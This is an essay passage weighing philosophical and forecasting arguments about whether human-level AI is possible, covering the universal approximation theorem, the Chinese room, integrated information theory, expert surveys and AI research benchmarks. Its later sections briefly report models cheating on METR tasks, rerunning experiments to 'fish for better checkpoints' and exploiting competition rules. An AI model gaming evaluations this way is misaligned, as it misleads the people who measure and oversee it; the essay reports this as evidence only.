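### The universal approximation theorem

Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical arguments for AI. One appeals to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. Take any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error ε, however small. Then some neural network *g* with a single hidden layer satisfies

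|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < ε

for every input *x* in the set. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can therefore represent it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, and training might never find it. They are right, so the theorem alone is a poor reason to expect human-level AI. They also argue, less convincingly, that the theorem applies to a fixed function with a bounded set of inputs, whereas human situations are open-ended and there may be no stable function to approximate. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday, but a finite table of responses to every possible personal history allows for that. Such a table is a stable function, though it is difficult to learn.

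### The argument from physics

The other argument is that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system, as David Deutsch proposed, and therefore a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, like the physical Church–Turing thesis. They add that a simulation would need the exact equations for a brain and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information, and that nobody can measure all of this. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible history, so it would not predict what an open environment will do next.

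The point about measurement is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. It has little bearing on coarser copies, and none on AI that doesn't copy brains. The final reply doesn't show that a simulation would be less capable than a person. A perfect simulation of a good doctor's brain would be as good at medicine as she is, even though neither could predict next year's epidemics.

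### Whether an AI has to model the brain

Going from line 4 to line 5 of the argument assumes that a machine can be intelligent only by modelling human intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023), a review of the 2022 book, rejects this assumption. Rapaport distinguishes getting the same results as a person from going through the same steps, and most AI researchers want only the results. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

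Rapaport also asks whether they have shown that no mathematical method could ever model complex systems fully, or only that nobody knows of one now. The first claim is much stronger and needs a proof. The book gives the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but it contains no comparable proof about the brain. To support the stronger claim, it cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport replies that nobody before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen calculus either.

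The argument from evolution applies here too. Natural selection had no mathematical model of the brain and could act only on past environments, yet it produced people who can fly aircraft and prove theorems. So a process shaped only by the past can produce abilities that work in new situations. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution had billions of years and a whole planet. That might mean AI would take a lot of resources to build, but it wouldn't make AI mathematically impossible.

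### People have partial models too

People face the same changing world as machines, and each person has only one short life to learn about it. If past experience were no guide to new situations, people would fail too. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. They do not explain how the brain does this. Since they are materialists, they must think that some physical process in the brain produces these responses, and they need a reason why no machine could do something equally useful.

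The ability is also less impressive than they suggest. Generals prepare for the previous war, and most economists did not foresee the financial crisis of 2008. Rapaport quotes the book as saying that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that is to replace people in complex tasks, but people manage with inexact predictions too. He adds that a model of everything would be useless, because anyone who tried to take account of everything could never act. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that approximations of a complex system drift exponentially away from reality. That matters for long-range prediction, as with chaotic weather, but a driver who keeps watching the road can keep correcting small errors.

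A method can succeed without a guarantee that it will. In early 2020 no doctor had been trained on patients with Covid-19, and no theorem guaranteed that older knowledge would apply. Much of what doctors knew about treating pneumonia helped anyway, and they changed their methods as evidence came in. Today's AI models are worse than people at adapting to new evidence, because most of what they know is fixed when training ends. They can look up recent information and keep notes, but they do not yet go on learning as a doctor does. Landgrebe and Smith identify a real weakness, though engineers can also retrain a model on new data.

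### Contaminated benchmarks

Rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, seem to contradict Landgrebe and Smith. They answer that many of these scores are unreliable. The main problem is contamination, where test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can score well through memorization.

Their chief example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes problems from private code, leading models at first scored only about 23%.

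Other tests have similar faults. When researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the missing option, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

This is good evidence that benchmark scores often exaggerate what models can do. It is slightly weaker than it looks because some of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified were tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. SWE-bench Pro also has longer and harder problems, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge. They add that a faulty test cannot show that an ability is absent, and that models are still improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to resist contamination.

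However, they predict that machines will fail if examiners keep the questions secret and continually replace them. Their reason is that machines cannot cope with text sequences that were not in their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost every long message a model receives is new to it and models usually reply sensibly.

A more charitable reading is that machines will fail at problems whose solutions are not in their training data. The best test is a problem that nobody had solved when the model was trained, because the data could not have included the answer. Claude's proof about invariant subspaces passes that test, as does its work on the Riemann hypothesis. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, which makes it the sort of system they have always said computers can handle. That reply is consistent with their theory, but they would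 have to give up the prediction about new questions and limit their claim to open-ended environments.

City traffic is such an environment. Waymo's cars can't be trained on future traffic, yet they crash less often than human drivers. Rapaport writes that Landgrebe and Smith demand a level of reliability from self-driving cars that only a mathematical proof can provide, a standard no human driver has met. However, Waymo's engineers keep updating the software, and a trip across a city takes less than an hour. The theory has been tested less on tasks that last for months and depend on other people's decisions, such as running a company through a recession.

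Forecasting would be a fair way to test Landgrebe and Smith's theory. Examiners could ask models and experienced people the same questions about elections, prices and wars, wait for the outcomes, and then repeat the test with new questions. The theory implies that the models will stay behind however many times the test is repeated. If the world is simply hard to predict, people and models should both do badly, and better training should be able to close any gap between them.

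## Objections about consciousness and understanding

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail at things people can do. The most famous philosophical arguments against machine minds instead start with a machine that succeeds, and are about whether it understands or feels anything. In 1950, Turing separated the question of what a machine can do from the question of whether it is conscious. He agreed that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before finding out how well a machine could play the imitation game.

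### The Chinese room

In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes, and the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. The argument is roughly:

1. Suppose that some program answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker does.
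2. Searle could carry out that program by hand and still understand no Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that Searle lacks.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Line 1 supposes perfect outputs from the start, so the argument can't show that a machine's answers will be any worse than a person's.

The most common reply is that Searle is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Some defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second mind, which does understand. Others suggest putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols connect to the things they stand for. Searle said that the camera would only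 supply more symbols. A third reply is that the program might simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man opening and closing water valves in the same pattern as the neurons, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about these replies, but none of them thinks the program's answers would be worse if it didn't understand Chinese.

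A real version of the room would be impractical only because it would be too slow. A language model that uses 100 billion stored numbers for each word does about 200 billion multiplications and additions per word. At one a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word. Computer chips can do the same steps in a fraction of a second, and this requires no more understanding than Searle has.

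People also use "understanding" for an ability. A teacher tests whether a pupil understands fractions by setting new problems and seeing whether the pupil notices a wrong answer. The room would pass any such test, because Searle stipulated that its answers are as good as a native speaker's. He denied that it has understanding in some further sense, which no test of its answers could detect. The claim that a language model makes mistakes with fractions because it doesn't understand them is about the ability. It may be true of a particular model, but the Chinese room argument doesn't support it.

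### When a simulation does the real job

Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not get anyone wet. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) gives the example of a chip that simulates photosynthesis perfectly but makes no glucose. However, a pocket calculator that imitates an accountant adding up a bill produces a real total.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says that a simulation is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is sufficient for that thing. A slightly different rule is easier to apply when judging performance, because it doesn't require deciding whether, for example, an accountant's work is computation. A program can do the real job if people want a pattern that would be just as good in another medium. An accountant's total is equally correct in ink or on a screen,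 but a farmer who needs water can't use a picture of it.

| Process | What people want from it | Can a program supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a bill | The right total | Yes |
| Proving a theorem | A series of valid steps | Yes |
| Playing chess | Good moves | Yes |
| Driving | Good decisions and a moving car | Only the decisions |
| Digestion | Nutrients from food | No |
| Rain | Water | No |

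The "no" answers matter less than they seem to. For example, a program that can't move a passenger across a city by itself can do so when it controls a motor, wheels and brakes.

Brains produce both patterns and substances. Lerchner compares an artificial heart, which pumps blood, with a real one, which also releases hormones, and says that patients with artificial hearts often have subtle health problems as a result. The brain also releases hormones into the blood, and a simulated brain would not. But a program can still supply the words of a contract, which are what a lawyer's brain contributes to it.

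Someone might reply that thinking is more like digestion, which a computer can simulate but not perform, than like addition, which it can perform. If "thinking" includes experience, this could be right, and then a simulated brain would not think, but a contract it wrote would be just as good.

### What the sceptics say about intelligence

Seth holds biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. His argument starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, and uses these predictions to keep the body alive. Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this regulation. Since the processes that keep the body alive go on inside every cell, it may be impossible to separate what the brain does from what it is made of at any level.

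Seth describes intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, and therefore writes that "sufficiently accurate simulations may count as realisations". However, consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some kinds of intelligence, and some abilities might depend on features of living matter that silicon can't reproduce well enough. Either would limit AI only if machines had no other way to do the same tasks equally well.

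Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to physical structure rather than to life. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a single whole, and a quantity called Φ (phi) measures this. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three tiny circuits, each with three on–off units. All three circuits count eight signals and then send one of their own, and they go through the same cycle of eight overall states. But their units are connected differently, so the first circuit has a high Φ, the second has a lower one, and the third does not form a single whole.

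IIT therefore implies that behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness. A feed-forward system, in which signals travel only from input to output, has a Φ of zero. Campero and colleagues point out that such a system can carry out any input–output function, so an unconscious system could do whatever a conscious one does. In 2015 Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote that digital computers would experience next to nothing even if they behaved exactly as people do.

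To copy 500 steps of a looping network with 1,000 units, a feed-forward network, which has no loops, may need a separate set of units for each step, or 500,000 in all. But under IIT, a machine can be unconscious without these extra units. An ordinary computer can run the looping network by reusing the same circuits, and IIT's supporters say the computer's Φ stays low because everything passes through components such as the central processor.

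Lerchner, a Google DeepMind researcher, agrees with Bishop and Nasuto that a computation is only an observer's description, and argues from this that no program can be conscious. (PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that Lerchner does not speak for the company.) Consider a circuit that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 otherwise. The circuit computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 5 volts means "false". Lerchner concludes that the computation depends on a conscious "mapmaker" who assigns the meanings, so consciousness must come before computation and can't result from it.

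Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that the labels are a matter of choice but argue that the circuit's organisation does not depend on them. Changing one input will change the output in some situations and not in others, whatever anyone calls 5 volts. If consciousness depends on this kind of causal organisation, Lerchner's argument does not rule it out in a computer. Ma and Kanai seem right about this, though they do not claim that any existing machine has the organisation that consciousness would require.

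Their disagreement does not affect what the circuit can do. Lerchner expects highly capable artificial general intelligence and calls it "a highly sophisticated, non-sentient tool". Lerchner also does not think that consciousness requires biology. A synthetic system with the right physical processes might be conscious, but because of those processes rather than its program.

### Fourteen objections at three levels

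Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to consciousness in digital machines into three levels taken from the neuroscientist David Marr. An objection can concern which outputs a system gives for which inputs, the algorithm that produces those outputs, or the physical system that runs the algorithm. The paper is about consciousness, but its levels are also a good way to find out which objections would limit performance.

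| Level | Objections | Bearing on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs (3) | Gödel's theorem; chaotic interaction between brain, body and surroundings; too much computation to be practical | Direct, if people use the ability in question to do some task |
| Algorithm (4) | Computer architecture; physical timing; analogue processing; the need for someone to use a representation | None on which answers are possible, but some on speed and energy |
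| Physical make-up (7) | Doubts about what counts as computing; IIT; puzzles about splitting a computer in two; electromagnetic fields; biological complexity; life itself; quantum effects | None directly, but some on the cost of copying a brain |

Two systems can differ in algorithm or physical make-up and still give the same outputs, so only the objections about inputs and outputs directly imply that a machine can't do something. These are the arguments of Lucas and Penrose, of Landgrebe and Smith, and of people who think the necessary computation is too large.

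Campero and colleagues also grade how strongly each objection counts against digital consciousness, but these grades have little to do with how well AI could perform. Integrated information theory gets the highest grade because its supporters say that digital consciousness is strictly impossible, yet the theory implies that unconscious systems could match any behaviour. The objection that consciousness would take too much computation gets a lower grade because it makes digital consciousness only impractical, but it would be a serious problem for AI if human performance took that much computation too.

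An objection can also change levels depending on how it is stated. The objection from analogue processing is about algorithms if a digital machine could get the same results by other steps, but about outputs if the brain's analogue processes compute something no program can. The same distinction applies to quantum effects, which is why Penrose's version threatens AI and Fisher's does not. Campero and colleagues leave the Chinese room out of their table because it is unclear whether it is an argument against a particular kind of program or against all computation. Either way, Searle assumes the answers are perfect, so the objection is not about outputs.

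Two algorithms can produce the same result but take very different amounts of time. To sort a million items, bubble sort, which swaps neighbouring items until the list is in order, can take about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, takes about 20 million. At a billion comparisons a second, bubble sort would take more than eight minutes and merge sort a fiftieth of a second. If the brain used an algorithm that digital computers could imitate only slowly, AI might be too expensive for some jobs, and it would fail at jobs it could not finish in time, such as braking a car.

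Hardware can matter in the same way. Digital computers use energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, so that any machine running a program gets the same result. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has proposed "mortal computation" instead, in which a program works only on the device that learned it and is lost when the device breaks. Seth thinks that brains, if they compute at all, probably work like this, which would help explain how they use so little energy. If so, AI on conventional chips may always cost more to power than a brain. That could delay its use for cheap work, but companies would still pay for it where the results were valuable enough.

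Biological detail would mainly increase the computation needed to emulate a brain. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by spreading freely through cell membranes, so an emulation might have to track it in a huge number of places.

### Whether consciousness does useful work

None of this would reassure someone who thinks that experience itself makes people better at certain tasks. The most plausible argument for this starts from evolution:

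1. Consciousness evolved because it helps animals to do something.
2. No unconscious system can do that thing as well.
3. Digital machines will never be conscious.
4. So people will always be better than digital machines at something.

Materialists can accept line 1, though epiphenomenalists reject it. Seth and Lerchner give reasons for line 3, and IIT also supports it. Most of the difficulty is in line 2.

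Experiments on people give some support to the idea that consciousness helps them hold on to information for a short time. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played volunteers a sound followed by a puff of air to the eye. When the sound was still playing as the puff arrived, people learned to blink in time whether or not they had noticed the connection. When a silent gap of up to a second separated the two, only those who had noticed the connection learned to blink.

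Consciousness may also help people combine mental steps. Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene (2009) flashed digits too briefly for people to see them consciously. People still did better than chance at adding two to the digit or judging whether it was larger than five, but they could not add two and then compare the result with five.

The brain does much of its skilled processing without conscious experience. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part or all of their field of view, but when made to guess, they can often point to objects there. One man whose strokes had destroyed the visual cortex on both sides walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything. People with severe damage to the cerebellum, which fine-tunes movement and contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, are clumsy but fully conscious.

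Blindsight can be evidence for either side. People who have it seldom use what they "see" unless someone prompts them, so a thirsty man might not reach for a glass of water in his blind field. Conscious sight seems to make information available for any purpose without prompting, which would be an advantage that evolution could favour.

But these results are all about how human brains do things. Holding a number for a second, adding two and comparing the result with five takes a few lines of code. Computers also routinely make one piece of information available to many processes. If consciousness is how brains manage these tasks, it may have evolved because it suited neurons. In 2014 Larissa Albantakis, Tononi and colleagues evolved small simulated creatures that had to catch or avoid falling blocks, and found that harder versions of the game tended to produce creatures with higher Φ. Each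 creature had only a few units, and looping connections let it do more with them. This supports the idea that integration makes efficient use of limited units, which matters less for a machine with billions to spare.

Pain is a harder case because, besides carrying information, it holds a person's attention and makes it difficult to keep using an injured leg. But a robot could have a damage signal that interrupted its other plans and could not easily be switched off by the robot itself, and the robot would then limp whether or not it felt anything.

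Language models already keep track of information through long conversations and combine many steps of reasoning. Either they are conscious, and line 3 of the argument is false, or those tasks do not require consciousness. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth observes that nobody seems to think AlphaFold is conscious, although its internal workings are rather similar to a language model's.

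A defender of the objection can still say that consciousness matters for something machines have not yet mastered, such as learning continually from experience. This may be true, and it is a more useful claim than most in this debate because engineers will find out whether it is. At present, the only evidence for it is that people are conscious when they learn this way. This is weak evidence, because people are also conscious when they play chess, which computers play well apparently without consciousness.

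### Moral status and emulated people

Whether machines are conscious matters greatly for ethics. If an AI system can suffer, people can wrong it, and if it can't, they may waste sympathy and resources on it. Seth thinks that creating conscious machines would be an ethical disaster, partly because it could multiply suffering very quickly, and warns that people will become attached to machines that merely seem conscious. Giving either kind of machine rights could make it harder to control or switch off. That might slow the spread of AI, but through law and public opinion rather than a limit on what AI can do.

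Experts disagree widely about AI consciousness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Seth acknowledges that biological naturalism is a minority view.

The same disagreement matters to people who hope to survive by having their brains emulated. Chalmers has argued that an emulation could be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, so it would be strange if experience faded or vanished during the process. Seth replies that no silicon part could respond in exactly the same way. Some neurons, for instance, seem to fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too.

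This reply is somewhat relevant to behaviour, because imperfect parts might change what the person does. But a part could fire at about the right times by calculating how much waste a real neuron would have built up, and brains already cope with neurons that misfire or die. A good enough emulation might therefore behave like the original even if Seth is right about consciousness.

Suppose that a dying engineer pays for such an emulation. It designs bridges as well as she did, remembers her children's birthdays and says that it is glad to be alive. If the right computation is enough for consciousness, it may well be telling the truth. If IIT is correct, it has almost no experience on a conventional computer, though it might have some on hardware whose physical connections resembled the brain's. If consciousness requires life, it feels nothing. Her employer could ignore whether the emulation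 is conscious, but she would want to know before paying for it, and her children would need to know before switching it off.

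## What the possibility is worth in a forecast

The Chinese room doesn't threaten a machine's performance, but a soul that steers neurons might, and so might a quantum collapse that no program can reproduce. Nobody has ruled these out, so anyone forecasting AI has to decide how likely they are to matter. A permanent limit on human-level AI requires all of the following:

1. The brain has a special ingredient, such as a soul or a non-computable physical process.
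2. People need the ingredient to do at least one cognitive task.
3. No method without the ingredient does that task as well.
4. Nobody can ever build the ingredient into a machine.

Lines 2 and 3 are the two conditions from the argument from tasks. Line 4 excludes anything engineers could add, such as a device that uses Penrose's quantum process. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain contains anything exotic, but their argument fits these steps if the ingredient is whatever lets people cope with situations that no data prepared them for.

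### Two imagined forecasters

Suppose Ruth thinks the brain is probably an ordinary physical organ, and Omar thinks it may well not be. Their figures are invented for illustration. Each figure is conditional on the earlier lines being true, so the forecasters can multiply the figures.

| Step | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| The ingredient exists | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| People need it for some task | 0.3 | 0.8 |
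| No other method does as well | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Nobody can ever build it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Permanent limit (product)** | **0.006** | **0.16** |

Omar's result is about 27 times Ruth's. If he adopted only her figure for whether people need the ingredient, his 0.16 would fall to 0.06. If he instead adopted only her figure for whether the ingredient exists, or only her figure for whether other methods fail, it would fall to 0.064. Adopting only her figure for whether anyone can build it would lower his result to 0.1. So they differ most over whether people need the ingredient, but almost as much over whether it exists and whether other methods fail.

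Philosophers argue most about whether the ingredient exists, but settling that question would change the forecast less than one might expect. If Ruth became certain that people have souls, and her other figures stayed the same, her estimate would rise only to 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03.

Ruth's other figures probably shouldn't stay the same, though. Multiplying several probabilities can easily give too low a number, because people tend to judge the later steps as if the earlier ones were still unlikely. If physiologists found a soul moving ions in a working brain, Ruth would have been badly wrong about minds, and she would have reason to doubt her view that machines can do without a soul. Suppose she therefore raised her last three figures to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Her estimate would then be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.024, four times what it was.

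Even so, the evidence seems to support Ruth's figures more than Omar's. Omar is 80% confident that people would need the ingredient for some task, but nobody has identified a task that requires it, and machines now do many of the tasks that sceptics once said required it.

### What one success should change

Suppose Omar expected the limit to show up in mathematics, and a machine then proves a famous conjecture. Before the proof, he gave this a probability of 0.8 if there is no permanent limit. If there is one, he gave it 0.2, since he might have been wrong about where the limit lies. By Bayes' rule, his new estimate is

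(0.16 × 0.2) / (0.16 × 0.2 + 0.84 × 0.8) = 0.032 / 0.704 ≈ 0.045.

The proof is evidence against a limit because it was four times as likely if there is no limit as if there is one. Someone who expected machines to prove theorems either way would have no reason to change their estimate of the chance of a limit.

If a machine proved a second conjecture, Omar would be wrong to put 0.045 through the same formula, which would give about 0.012. Once a machine has proved one hard theorem, another such proof is likely even if machines will never be able to do something quite different.

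The same problem can affect the first update. Suppose Omar's 0.16 was made up of 0.06 for a limit on mathematical insight and 0.10 for a limit on leading other people. The proof rules out the limit on insight but has no bearing on leadership, so he should end up at 0.10 / 0.94, or about 0.11. To get that result, he should have put the chance of a proof given a limit at 0.5 instead of 0.2. An AI's beating people at one kind of task is strong evidence about similar tasks, but only weak evidence about tasks that people do with different abilities.

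### Forecasts that depend on a computable brain

Some forecasts of human-level AI would lose their basis if the brain did something no computer can do. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030, and Chalmers notes that this date relied on an estimate of when people could emulate a whole brain. In a 1996 essay, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky extrapolated trends in computer hardware to predict a singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, by 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete. Chalmers thought hardware was a poor guide because the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

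Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was a more careful forecast of this type. It estimated, partly from the brain, how much computation training a powerful AI system would take. One estimate assumed that a brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to 10²⁴ operations over the first 10⁹ seconds of life, or about 32 years.

If part of the brain's work is non-computable, no number of operations is equivalent to it, and the calculation has no basis. If the work is computable but takes place in every tubulin, the total might be a hundred million times larger, or 10³². Even if neither is true, the calculation is only a rough guide, since the largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations several years ago and produced models well short of human level.

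More recent forecasts mostly extrapolate from what trained systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete at a set success rate such as 50% or 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that asked people to predict this measure. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3.1 hours.

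Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, uses METR's measure and scores on the programming test SWE-bench to argue that AI is taking over AI research. This kind of argument depends on the trend continuing and on the tested tasks being a fair sample of the tasks that matter. It doesn't depend on how brains work, including whether they are computable, though a special ingredient could still make the trend stop short of some ability.

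A more immediate problem for trend forecasts is that the measurements are becoming unreliable. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the horizon at 50% success was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. For a forecast of the next few years, uncertainty of this size matters far more than Ruth's 0.006.

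### What researchers and philosophers believe

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The combined answers of 1,714 respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2047.

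Another 774 people answered a very similar question about when machines could do every occupation, and their combined answers did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. The estimates also depended on how people were asked for probabilities. People who estimated the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away on average, while the answers of people who estimated the chance by a given year implied 34 years. All of these dates are rough estimates.

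The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more recent survey in April and May 2026, part of a series that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced with a panel of 339 experts. For this survey, AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

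The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these answers suggest even odds of AGI by about 2057. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The remaining 20% includes the possibility that something about brains makes AGI impossible, but it also covers wars, bans, high costs, slow progress and disagreement within the panel. Omar's 0.16 would be typical of these experts only if most of their doubt were about permanent limits. But the survey can't rule out limits on rare tasks, because a system could fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and still meet the definition.

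Individual forecasters also leave room for doubt without saying how much of it is about the nature of the brain. Tomasik gave human-level AI about a 75% chance of arriving within roughly 300 years, barring major disasters. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat more than half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

AI progress has recently tended to come sooner than experts expected. In an early survey of the panel, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. By the end of November 2026, AI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

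Philosophers are much more divided about the mind than AI researchers seem to be about AGI. In the 2020 survey cited earlier on dualism, about 1,730 philosophers answered the question "Mind: physicalism or nonphysicalism?" About 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism, and 32% non-physicalism. On a separate question, 67% said that the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, and 18% said that he does.

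The 32% is not the probability that the special ingredient exists, because the survey did not include a question on whether anything about the brain would stop a machine from doing what people do. Many non-physicalists think experience has no effect on behaviour, or none that would break the laws of physics. Penrose's non-computable process is physical, so someone who believes in it could answer "physicalism".

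### A test of invention

A limit on invention would be the most serious kind. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a test of whether models can invent a training method by themselves. Owen and Bye chose a technique from a recent paper, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen that paper, 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each and no internet access. Each model had to develop a new method that beat a strong existing one, and Owen and Bye compared the improvement with SDPO's.

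Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method slowed training, and accounting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable's method didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get better-looking results by chance. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well.

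A lack of inventiveness can't fully explain this, though someone who believes in a special human capacity for invention could cite it as evidence. Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and in a separate experiment they gave Fable 5 the full text. None of these models matched the original result either. If the models had lacked only the insight behind SDPO, seeing the paper should have been enough, so at least part of the problem must be in carrying out the research, such as writing the code correctly and knowing when to persist after a bad result. Fable 5.1, for instance, tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

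The test also set a high standard. Epoch AI picked a technique already known to work, and many human researchers with the same budget would presumably fail to invent one as good. The test involved only one technique, so it is weak evidence about invention in general.

### How to recognise a permanent limit

We can't tell from a single test whether a failure reflects a permanent limit or unfinished work. Chalmers acknowledged that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult by 2010. Machines can now do much of what they couldn't do then, so it helps to look at how failures change over time.

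AI agents are getting better at tasks close to Epoch AI's. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* on a test in which agents try to improve another model by training it further. Scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. In a competition to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record, but *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable beat it by 7.6%. People had to regrade Fable's work because some of its other apparent gains came from exploiting the rules.

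Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two research projects in which agents produced papers that the evaluators rejected, and attributes this to a lack of creativity and judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on Epoch AI's own work, in which none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These results show that there are gaps, but they don't tell us whether the gaps are permanent.

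A permanent limit should produce a different pattern from unfinished work:

| What to look at | Unfinished work | Permanent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scores over many years | Rise, perhaps slowly | Stay flat while scores on similar tasks rise |
| AI systems built in different ways | Differ in how well they do | All stop at about the same level |
| Extra time, memory, tools and data | Help | Make no difference |
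| Skilled people under the same conditions | May also fail | Reliably succeed |

To look for tasks on which AI never improves, researchers could use a list like the one in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A flat score on one task would not be enough evidence of a limit, because scores can also stay flat when nobody is working on the task or when the examiners' answers are wrong. But if one task stayed at 0 for fifteen years despite heavy spending by companies, while the others reached 5, that would be a good reason to suspect a limit.

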